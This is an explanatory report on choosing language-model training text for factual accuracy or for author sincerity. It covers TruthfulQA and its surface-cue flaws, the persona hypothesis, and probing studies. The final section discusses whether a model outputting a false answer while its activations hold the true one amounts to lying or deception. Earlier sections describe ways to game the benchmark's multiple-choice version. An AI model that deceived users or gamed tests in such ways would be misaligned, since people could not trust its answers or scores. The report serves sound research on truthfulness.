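# Selecting Training Text for Factual Accuracy and for Truthfulness in Language Models

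## Selecting training text for accurate claims or for sincere assertion

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of text taken mostly from the web. The people who wrote that text were variously informing, guessing, joking, inventing and deceiving. Developers who want factually reliable answers can try to choose better text. They might keep documents whose claims are correct or documents whose authors meant what they wrote, two similar-sounding criteria that would give them different sets of documents.

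### What next-token prediction rewards

Training begins with pretraining, by far the longest stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If the tokens so far are x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ and the author's next token is xᵢ, the model's penalty is −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). This is close to zero when the model gave the author's token a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the penalty across the whole corpus.

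No term in that formula depends on whether the text is true. Suppose that a hundred authors begin a sentence in the same way and seventy of them finish it with the same popular mistake. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the mistake a probability of 70%. A model that put nearly all its probability on the correct ending would have a much higher average penalty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, suggested that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, repeated common falsehoods because it was good at its training objective, so making the same kind of model larger would not be expected to fix the problem. The paper called this argument speculative. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) qualifies it, reporting that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, though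 this advantage varies with the kind of error in the corpus.

Imitation also distorts how a model expresses ignorance. People write "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's. As Evans and colleagues pointed out, a model that copies them faithfully does not learn to write "I don't know" about the things it does not know itself.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Training at this stage can penalise falsehoods directly, but only those that the people choosing the examples or rating the answers can recognise. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) doubts that good enough pretraining text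 would make this stage unnecessary, since pretraining alone does not teach a model to follow what its users ask for.

### Terms that the literature uses loosely

Factual accuracy, in what follows, is a property of text: its claims agree with the world, or at least with the best outside reference available. Truthfulness and honesty are properties of a model. Evans and colleagues put them in logical form, with a third term for a system that has no false beliefs:

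- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Undeluded: for every statement S, if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful. An honest system may still state an error it learned in training. A system that states nothing passes as both truthful and honest, so a useful test must also measure whether the answers are informative. In practice, "truthful" means that a system rarely states falsehoods.

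Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because an inspector can check a statement against the world without knowing what the system believes. Enforcing honesty alone would also leave a loophole. If training rewards both honesty and stating some convenient falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Truthfulness here has the narrow sense, which they distinguished from a broad sense that also forbids misleading people with true statements.

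Judging whether a model is honest requires some account of its beliefs, meaning what it treats as true, whether or not its output agrees. Researchers estimate these beliefs from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, or with a probe. To build a probe, they run the model on many statements that they have labelled true or false, record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those activations. If the classifier succeeds on new statements, the activations contain information about which statements are true, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. Intent here refers only to what a person writing a text or asking a question is trying to do, such as inform, amuse, mislead or obtain an accurate answer.

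Papers define factuality and truthfulness differently. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, defined faithfulness as consistency with a specified set of documents. They noted that other researchers call this property factuality even when the documents are nonsense, so a correct summary of a bogus recipe for a cow egg omelette would count as "factual". They defined truthfulness as consistency with objective reality, and added a third property, trusted source alignment, which is consistency with what trusted publishers have written on matters too controversial or uncertain for anyone to settle. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), despite its title, scores answers for "truthfulness", and one of its two methods does this by measuring their consistency with reference texts. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas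 as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, applied "truthful" to text instead of models, and defined truthful text as text that agrees with facts most experts in the field accept.

These definitions differ when the experts are wrong. A 1970 medical textbook might attribute stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, as most doctors did then. Joshi and colleagues would count that text as truthful when it appeared, and a model that repeated it would have been well aligned with trusted sources. Evans and colleagues would say the model had stated a falsehood, but not a negligent one, because they reserve that word for statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false. None of the three definitions depends on whether the textbook's author was sincere.

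Factuality curation means selecting or correcting training text so that its claims agree with an outside reference. Truthfulness filtering means selecting training text by whether its writer is asserting what they believe to be true. The second definition is this report's own, because the literature has no settled term for the practice.

### Six documents about stomach ulcers

Six short documents, invented for the purpose, show how the two procedures diverge.

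| Document | Content | Factuality curation | Truthfulness filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entry | A correct account of how the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers | Keeps | Keeps |
| Textbook of 1970 | A sincere but mistaken account that blames stress and acid | Removes or corrects | Keeps |
| Novel | A village doctor cures ulcers with water from a magic spring | Removes | Removes |
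| Satirical article | A minister bans worrying in order to empty the hospitals | Removes | Removes |
| Advertisement | "Thousands of ulcer patients buy our tonic every month", which is true of a tonic that does nothing | Keeps | Removes |
| Scam | An email offering pills that the sender knows to be chalk as an overnight cure | Removes | Removes |

The encyclopaedia entry is the only one of the six documents that both procedures keep. Factuality curation also keeps the advertisement, because every sentence in it is accurate, and truthfulness filtering also keeps the textbook, because its author believed every word. Both remove the novel, the satire and the scam, but for different reasons. Factuality curation removes them because the novel's spring, the satire's ban and the scam's cure do not exist. Truthfulness filtering removes the novel and the satire because the novelist and the satirist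 were not asserting these things, and the scam because the scammer asserts what he knows to be false.

The advertisement is harder to classify because its author believes each sentence but not the overall message, that the tonic cures ulcers. A filter applied sentence by sentence would keep it. Truthfulness filtering, as meant here, depends on the message the writer is trying to convey, so it removes the advertisement. Evans and colleagues drew the same distinction between narrow and broad truthfulness, but they applied it to models rather than to the people who wrote the training text.

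Professional fact-checkers often encounter such cases. Bashlovkina and colleagues collected 20,871 claims that accredited fact-checking organisations had reviewed, and 6,646 of the verdicts, about a third, could not be reduced to true or false. These included attempts to mislead without lying, mixtures of true and false, satire, and statements that had once been true. Even a plain claim can become false over time. "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 but false by 2023, so a curator who checks an old document against a current reference will reject sentences that were correct when written.

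The two procedures also call for different evidence. With a good reference, a curator can check a claim without knowing who made it. Sincerity depends on the writer's state of mind, which a curator has to guess from genre, publisher and style. Proposals tend to mix the two procedures. Evans and colleagues suggested making a corpus more accurate by giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists, but this rule selects kinds of author, most of whom are both well informed and sincere.

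Whether the textbook or the advertisement is better training text depends on what a model learns from it. The textbook contains a false claim from a writer trying to inform, while the advertisement contains true claims from a writer trying to make a sale. If a model only accumulated individual claims, the advertisement would be the better document to keep. If a model also learns what kinds of people write, and what else they tend to write, the benefit of keeping the textbook may outweigh the harm from its error.

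### Inferring what a writer is trying to do

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the most direct argument that models do learn about writers. It uses a model from the philosophy of action to describe how a corpus is produced. An author has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U. The language model receives only U, but B, D and I shape U, so a network that estimates them from the first half of a page can predict the second half better. For example, predicting what follows "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" depends on estimating what else a person with that belief would be likely to think, even though the belief is false and rare.

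On this basis, Andreas claimed that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author whose text they are continuing, and that these representations causally affect what the models write next.

Andreas illustrated both with a toy encyclopaedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, with no indication of who wrote each one. The encyclopaedia as a whole contradicts itself, but 31% of the articles that the trained network generated were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author. The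 remaining 36% fitted only an O-type author. These shares are close to the equal mixture in the training data. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token recovered the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas describes a similar result for real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, leaving out the star ratings. One unit in the trained network tracked whether a review was favourable, matching the ratings (reduced to positive or negative) with 92% accuracy. The researchers could control whether the network wrote positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

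This does not yet go very far towards recognising sincerity. Every author in the toy encyclopaedia writes what he believes, including the O-types, who believe too much. The network therefore inferred belief without having to distinguish authors who hold a belief from authors who pretend to. The reviews come nearer to intent, but a star rating records the attitude that a reviewer expressed, and paid reviewers express enthusiasm too. Scammers also try to write like encyclopaedists. Honest writers may still leave recognisable traces in real text, but this needs to be tested. Joshi and colleagues have proposed that truthful writers share enough features for a model to treat them as a group.

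Andreas was cautious about real models. In one of his samples from a version of GPT-3, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then two sentences later remembers her mother always making it for her. He also denied that a network trained on many disagreeing authors has any beliefs as a whole, and attributed the beliefs to whichever author it is imitating at the time. This complicates measuring a model's beliefs, since a probe might be detecting the opinions of the prompt's imagined author.

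### The person who asks the question

Like the people who wrote the corpus, a person who questions the finished model has an intent, and it may differ from that of anyone who wrote about the subject. When asked for a reasonable defence against someone suspected of being a vampire in real life, GPT-3 advised inviting the suspect in and staking them. That advice might suit a novelist, but the words "in real life" suggest that the questioner wanted the literal truth. Most people who write about vampires are telling stories, and the model answered in the style of those stories.

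To answer reliably, a model must therefore infer both what an informed, sincere writer would say and whether the questioner wants an answer from such a writer. The choice of training text mainly affects the first inference. Evidence for the second comes from the wording of the question, any instructions before it, and fine-tuning, which can make the accurate answer the default. A model that recognises satire very well could still answer a worried patient with a joke if nothing in its training connected worried patients with wanting a straight answer.

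### TruthfulQA, a test built on popular errors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the benchmark that made imitation a standard concern, distinguishes two causes of false answers. When GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), it had not learned its training data well enough, and a larger model should do better. Other false answers are likely under the training data because people often write them. Lin and colleagues called these imitative falsehoods and predicted that larger models would produce more of them.

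TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories that include health, law, conspiracies and fiction. For the first 437, any candidate question that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly was discarded. The other 380 were written afterwards, drawing on that experience, but were not tested on the model. Claims are judged literally, so one that holds only within a tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. This standard assumes that the questioner wants facts about the real world, whatever the topic. "No comment" counts as truthful, so informativeness is scored separately.

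The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the human. The human figures come from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes each.

Larger models generally did worse. The biggest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an openly available relative of GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The pattern arises partly because small models avoided falsehoods by giving uninformative answers. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, because larger models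 also did worse when choosing among given answers, although no model did much better than chance on that task.

To test whether they had picked questions that merely exploited GPT-3's particular weaknesses, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia of the same form. On these controls, truthfulness rose with model size in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little. Both results suggest that the false answers came from imitating training text rather than from a quirk of phrasing, though Lin and colleagues conceded that they could not exclude weaknesses connected with meaning.

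### What later work found wrong with it

Most of the problems with TruthfulQA concern its multiple-choice version, which became popular because it is easy to score. Each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones, many of which paraphrase one another. Two options that mean the same thing cannot both be the single right answer, so a test-taker can rule them out. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question. In January 2025, Lin and colleagues responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new version, which suggests that the models had not been exploiting the paraphrases.

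In the replacement too, the wording of an answer often gives away whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the questions, it picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. They also cite an experiment in which a small language model, fine-tuned on the answer options alone, reached 83%. Negation is the main cue. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false answers. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference is legitimate, because the right response to a popular misconception is often "No".

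The surface cues affect more than benchmark scores, because researchers also train truth probes on TruthfulQA questions. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs that reversed the usual cues, putting the hedges and negations in the false answer and making the true one a bare assertion. A classifier trained on the full benchmark, using the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B, chose the true answer in 26.7% of these pairs, far below chance. When trained on a subset of 476 pairs from which they had removed most of the surface cues, it chose correctly 45.0% of the time. The original classifier had evidently learned the style of TruthfulQA's true answers more than it had learned to distinguish true from false.

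TruthfulQA has also become less reliable with age. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, found 47% of TruthfulQA online, where models can learn it in pretraining, and found that such contamination tends to raise accuracy. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to grade free-form answers automatically, but *HalluLens* (2025) notes that this model is now deprecated. Recent scores on the free-form version therefore come from other judges and are not directly comparable with the early ones.

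Current scores are hard to interpret. In January 2025, Lin and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they had tested, was probably close to human performance on the two-answer version, although nobody had measured a human baseline for it. They also reported that larger models no longer did worse. Yet Namjoo and colleagues quote a top score of only 66.9% from one public leaderboard in May 2026, achieved by a small model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. The leaderboard presumably lacks results for most of the strongest models.

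## How a model learns to tell truthful writers from untruthful ones

Reliable text on one subject can improve a model's answers on another only if the model groups careful writers together across subjects, such as a cardiologist and a historian who share few facts. A model can learn to imitate both a cardiologist and a conspiracy theorist by learning each one's opinions, without learning that the cardiologist resembles the historian. Joshi and colleagues proposed that next-token prediction alone can produce this grouping. They published the idea, which they call the persona hypothesis, in 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

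### The persona hypothesis

No source on the web is right about everything, so a model cannot learn a general notion of truth by imitating one perfect author. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it connects many authors who are reliable on different subjects, because their writing has other features in common. A persona is a cluster of authors who resemble each other in this way. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, both write formally and agree on many facts, including that COVID vaccines are safe. InfoWars and Before It's News, two sites that publish conspiracy theories, share a different set of features and so belong to a different persona.

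The hypothesis treats each piece of text as the result of two random draws:

θ_agent ∼ p_agent(· | λ_persona)

x ∼ p_text(· | θ_agent)

An agent is any source of text, and θ_agent stands for its beliefs and style. The persona, λ_persona, determines which agents are likely, and agents from the truthful persona have similar values of θ_agent. As in Andreas's account of a single author, the language model receives only the text x and has to infer what produced it. The style of a page is evidence about the agent and therefore about the persona, and the persona is evidence about what the page will claim next.

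The hypothesis is that a language model infers the writer's persona from the context, represents it in its activations and continues the text accordingly. Under this hypothesis, it can do so only if the truthful agents in its training data have features in common.

The wording of a question can change the probability of a correct answer, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that truthful and untruthful writers produce equal amounts of text about vaccines, and that 95% of the truthful writers and 10% of the untruthful ones would answer a question correctly. If both groups ask the question equally often, its wording gives no evidence about the persona, and the best prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 53%. Now suppose the question is "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" and untruthful writers ask it ten times as often. The probability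 of the truthful persona falls to 1/11, and the probability of a correct answer falls to about 18%. A model that only repeated the most common claim about vaccines would be unaffected by the difference in wording.

Joshi and colleagues limited the hypothesis to falsehoods that people have written, such as conspiracy theories. It does not cover falsehoods that a model makes up.

### A probe that reads only the question

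If a model infers a persona while processing a question, its activations should indicate whether its answer will be truthful before it starts writing the answer. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers fine-tuned in 2023 to follow instructions. They gave it the TruthfulQA questions and scored its answers with the automatic grader that Lin and colleagues had built. They then trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict the scores from the activations at each question's last token, and tested the probes on the other half.

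The best probe, on the seventeenth layer, had an F1 score of about 65%, averaged over 20 random splits. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects. The probe did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question. Its score rose as it covered more of the question, and adding the whole answer improved the score only slightly.

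The signal is modest and may not have much to do with truth. Joshi and colleagues pointed out that the probe had no access to the answer, so it was probably detecting the question's style or a false presupposition, like the one in "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" They also checked whether the probe was only detecting topics that Alpaca handled well. Tested within each of the six largest categories, it beat guessing in five, but it did much better on economics than on stereotypes. They thought this might mean that truthful writers form several small clusters instead of one large one.

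### Fine-tuning on true answers, false answers and trivia

To test whether a persona controls what Alpaca writes, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, about 650, paired with true answers. They then tested it on the other 164. The questions are factually unrelated. For example, learning that blood type does not affect personality does not help the model decide whether one day's weather reflects the climate. In a second run, they fine-tuned it on false answers instead.

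They also fine-tuned Alpaca on random samples of the same size from two ordinary question-and-answer collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. Finally, they tested every version on 83 misconception questions from the BigBench benchmark, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | BigBench misconceptions, human graders |
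|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA, false answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The margins of error are roughly 4 to 8 percentage points for TruthfulQA and 10 or 11 for BigBench. The human graders were members of the research team.

Training Alpaca on true answers raised its truthfulness on unseen questions from 39% to 74%, as scored by the automatic grader, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on the same amount of correct trivia answers did not raise the score, which was 38% with MS MARCO and 24% with TriviaQA. This suggests that the increase to 74% did not come merely from practice at answering questions or from seeing correct examples of any kind.

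Joshi and colleagues attribute this to trivia questions having no popular false answers. For instance, TriviaQA includes a question about the collective name of the four holy books of Hinduism. A doctor and a conspiracy theorist who know the answer will both write "the Vedas", so the answer doesn't help the model tell them apart. If the question is what happens when you smash a mirror, the answer "the glass breaks" does help separate truthful writers from untruthful ones, because many people would add seven years of bad luck. On this account, an example teaches truthfulness only when truthful and untruthful writers would answer differently. A curator who checks both answers for accuracy will pass them, even though they affect the model quite differently.

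The explanation does not account for the fall after fine-tuning on TriviaQA. That training may have taught Alpaca to give a short, definite answer to every question, whereas TruthfulQA often calls for rejecting the question's premise. If so, the control differed from the main experiment in style as well as in whether the questions had popular false answers. Joshi and colleagues noted that many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and that "no" is often the right answer. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of such questions could learn to contradict the questioner without learning anything about truthful writers.

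They included BigBench to guard against this possibility, but its results are less impressive. True answers raised truthfulness on it by only five points, well within the margin of error, while false answers lowered it by more than twenty. So the evidence that untruthfulness carries over to another benchmark is much stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

In another test, they withheld whole categories of TruthfulQA from the fine-tuning, such as all 104 questions on misconceptions or all 283 on specialised fields like law and health. Truthfulness on the withheld category rose nearly as much as when it was included. The improvement therefore can't be explained by the model learning each category's facts separately, but the withheld questions came from the same benchmark and are phrased in similar ways to the rest.

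The fine-tuning also needed few examples. Training on a fifth of the questions, about 160, worked as well as training on four fifths. Even without fine-tuning, placing twenty examples in the prompt produced a substantial gain, though ten did not. Joshi and colleagues argue that so few examples are more likely to activate a persona that Alpaca already had than to teach it a new one. Twenty examples might also be enough to prompt a habit of contradiction.

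### Arithmetic with two readings

Testing the second part of the hypothesis, that truthful authors in the corpus must have features in common, requires changing the corpus and training again. Joshi and colleagues did this with small networks and an invented arithmetic. Each line of the corpus names an agent and gives an equation, in the form "agent | x op y = z". Every operator has two interpretations, one designated true and the other false.

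For one of their operators, written ★ for convenience, the true reading adds the last digit of x to the last digit of 2y. The false reading adds the first digit of 2x to the last digit of y. These give different answers to 37 ★ 24:

- True reading: the last digit of 37 is 7 and the last digit of 48 is 8, so the answer is 15.
- False reading: the first digit of 74 is 7 and the last digit of 24 is 4, so the answer is 11.

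Truthful agents use the true reading with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and untruthful agents use it with a probability between 0 and 0.2. An agent with a probability of 0.9 would complete 37 ★ 24 with 15 nine times in ten and with 11 the other time. The true reading is no simpler or more natural than the false one, so the network can tell the two apart only by which agents use each.

The first experiment had four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In one corpus, agents A and B were truthful about every operator, and C and D were truthful about none. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so every operator had a truthful agent but no agent was generally reliable. Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer network on each corpus, then trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the network's answer would be true. On the remaining operators,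 the probes did better when the corpus contained a cluster of truthful agents, whatever the number of operators. Without the cluster, results varied much more from run to run.

The second experiment, with seven agents and four operators, tested whether a network would extend an agent's truthfulness to an operator that agent had never used. In the table, each group of four marks covers operators 1 to 4 in order. A ✓ means the agent usually uses the true reading of the operator, ✗ means the agent usually uses the false reading, and ? means the corpus leaves out the agent's equations with that operator.

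| Agent | Corpus with a truthful cluster | Corpus without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ |
| B | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| C | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| D | ✗ ✗ ✗ ? | ✗ ✗ ✗ ? |
| E | ✗ ✗ ✓ ? | ✗ ✗ ✓ ? |
| F | ✗ ✓ ✓ ? | ✗ ✓ ✓ ? |
| G | ✓ ✓ ✓ ? | ✓ ✓ ✓ ? |

When the corpus contained a truthful cluster, the network generalised as the hypothesis predicts. The probability it gave to the true reading of operator 4 rose with the agent's truthfulness on the other three operators, from D, the least truthful of the four agents, to G, the most truthful. Without the cluster, the network gave the false reading the higher probability for G. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to G's closest match in that corpus, A, who agrees with G about operators 1 and 2 but uses the false reading of operator 4.

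A preference for the most common answer cannot explain the difference, because in both corpora two of the three agents who use operator 4 usually interpret it correctly. The corpus without a cluster had plenty of correct examples from B and C, but these did not help with G because B and C had little else in common with G. This suggests that including a fact in the training text may not be enough, and that the fact may also need to come from writers who resemble the other reliable writers.

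### Storing both answers and picking one

A network might infer the persona first and compute only the answer that persona would give, or it might compute both answers and use the persona to choose between them. To find out which, Joshi and colleagues examined the network trained on the corpus with a truthful cluster. They trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one, using activations from before the answer was complete. For 37 ★ 24, the possible answers 15 and 11 share their first digit, so the probes would read the activations at the 1 and predict the next digit.

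Both probes succeeded for every agent. In equations from D, the least truthful agent, they recovered the true answer 92.7% of the time and the false answer 96.4% of the time. For G, the most truthful, they recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79.3% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operator were right only 45% to 48% of the time with true readings and about 25% with false ones. Joshi and colleagues concluded that the network computes both answers and outputs one according to the persona. If large models work the same way, a little fine-tuning could make them more truthful, because it would only need to change which answer they output.

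The probes show that both answers are available, but not that a represented persona determines which one the model gives, because nobody altered that representation to see whether the answer changed. The problem is also harder for a large model, because most questions have many possible wrong answers and the model may never have learned the right one.

### Whether the learned feature is only style

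In the arithmetic corpus, each line begins with the agent's name. Web pages often have no such label. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged this difference, but argued that language models can encode agents' properties even when the text does not state them. Andreas's toy encyclopaedia gives this claim some support, since his network recovered the type of author without any label.

They acknowledged two other simplifications. Their truthful agents agree about nearly every operator, while real experts often disagree. They also made true and false answers equally hard to compute, which leaves open whether true statements are simpler to model in real text.

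It is harder to establish what the learned feature is. Joshi and colleagues take no position on what links truthful writers. They allow that it could be a formal style, agreement on certain facts, or labels on fact-checking websites. A definition this broad is hard to refute. They accept that the feature may be spurious, and that without knowing its nature nobody can conclude that models have robustly learned the concept of truthfulness. They argue that the feature is probably at least somewhat meaningful because fine-tuning improved answers to new kinds of question, but the five-point gain on BigBench is weak support for this.

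Namjoo and colleagues provide a reason to suspect negation in particular. When they removed the count of negations from their surface-feature classifier, its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one percentage point. Alpaca could have learned the same cue when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it on those true answers. Repeating the fine-tuning on Namjoo and colleagues' cleaned subset of the benchmark would help test this explanation. If truthfulness still rose by 35 points, negation could not be the main cause.

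### Confidence as a rival explanation

The question-only probe may have detected whether Alpaca had the relevant knowledge rather than what sort of writer it was imitating. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each new question by its position along that direction.

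They measured success as the chance that a correctly answered question scores higher than a wrongly answered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The direction trained on TriviaQA reached 0.73 to 0.83 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it reached only 0.50 to 0.60.

Questions to which the models replied "I don't know" scored even lower than those they answered incorrectly. One model's highest-scoring questions included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues concluded that the direction could be read as measuring confidence.

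Joshi and colleagues chose TriviaQA as a control because its questions reveal little about a persona. If probes can predict success on TriviaQA from the question alone, then their success on TruthfulQA is not, by itself, evidence that the model inferred a persona. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the probes' success. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the text of the questions, without access to the models' activations. For five of the six models, it predicted success on TriviaQA better than the direction did, though it did worse for every model on cities and birth years. Joshi and colleagues compared their probe with guessing, not with a text classifier.

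However, confidence does not obviously explain the arithmetic experiments or the effect of fine-tuning with false answers. A model can also be confident about a popular misconception, so confidence should be a poor guide to truthfulness on TruthfulQA. To separate the confidence and persona explanations, one could train a direction on TriviaQA and apply it to TruthfulQA. If it predicted truthful answers as well as the original probe did, the probing results would support the persona explanation much less.

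*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies the method to newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It uses separate probes for how hard a question is for people and how often the model answers it correctly, which helps distinguish questions that are hard for everyone from those that expose a gap in a particular model.

These studies also cast doubt on the idea of one general feature for truth. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from narrow sets of questions were mostly at right angles to one another, and so had almost nothing in common. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which builds on the persona hypothesis, describes a proposed "truthfulness spectrum", in which some directions apply across many subjects and others to only one. Both fit Joshi and colleagues' uneven results across topics and their suggestion that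 truthful writers may form many small clusters.

### Recognising an intent and acting on it

An accurate answer also depends on recognising that the questioner wants one. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, a July preprint by an independent researcher, tested whether models represent what a person wants from a message. In the main experiment, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages in each pair end in identical words and differ only in an earlier clause, such as "I'm proud of this one" or a request to be blunt about the flaws.

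Kwon trained a probe on the activations at the end of the message and tested it on phrasings that were not in its training data. The probe identified the sender's intent perfectly in all six models, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than guessing. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at the sixth layer to 100% at the twenty-fourth. Kwon took this rise as evidence that the model computes the intent, since a probe that only detected particular words would do well from the earliest layers. By the same reasoning, the probe that Joshi and colleagues used may have partly detected wording, because it already beat guessing in very early layers.

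The models were much less consistent in what they did with this information. When people wanted recognition, three of the models withheld criticism only 57% to 65% of the time, and usually offered unrequested feedback in the remaining cases. The other three withheld it 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon also detected the intent with 99% accuracy in versions of two models that had only been pretrained. This suggests that ordinary text is enough for a model to learn to represent this intent, and that later training may influence whether the model acts on it. Kwon does not claim to know why the models differ, and a test planned in advance to find out was inconclusive.

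Instructions and direct changes to the activations both affected the behaviour. In the smallest model, an explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised the success rate from 65% to 93%, while a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. Adding a learned direction to the activations, with no instruction, raised it to 98%. But on two of the models, the added direction also suppressed most of the criticism that other people had explicitly requested.

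A probe that distinguishes "be blunt" from "I'm proud of this one" may be detecting only the meaning of a stated request. Kwon therefore ran a version in which the sender only implied what they wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or that it would go into a portfolio. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, but a word-counting classifier was right 65% of the time, so the wording alone revealed part of the answer. When the contrast was between wanting support and wanting help, probes still detected the intent in every model. Changing the activations along the learned direction worked no better than changing them along random directions.

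These contrasts show that models can represent some intents without acting on them, but none involves wanting the truth. A model might also represent a request for an accurate answer without acting on it. A researcher could test this more directly by asking a model the same question about defence against vampires twice, once after a sentence from a novelist and once after a sentence from a frightened neighbour, and checking whether the model represents the difference and whether its answer changes.

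### Why a hidden true answer does not prove an intent to deceive

Some studies compared the probability that a model assigns to a statement with a probe's output for that statement. The two sometimes disagreed, and the probes tended to be more accurate. Some researchers concluded that a model is lying when it outputs a false answer but a probe finds the true one in it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) later examined this interpretation.

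Liu and colleagues found that most of the disagreements between the probe and the model's output had causes other than deception. In some cases, which they called confabulation, the output gives a confident answer when the probe is uncertain. In others, which they called heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output is more accurate on others. They called a disagreement deception only when the probe confidently supports the true answer and the output confidently gives a false one, and they found few such cases. They tested only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are old and small, so the proportions may be different in current systems.

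Even a confident contradiction would not show that a model intends to deceive. Researchers at Anthropic define a model's lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and deliberately leave out intent. This definition suits cases like the small arithmetic network, which typically gives the false answer when it completes an equation for an untruthful agent, even though its activations also contain the true one. It gives the false answer because it has learned to predict what that agent would write.

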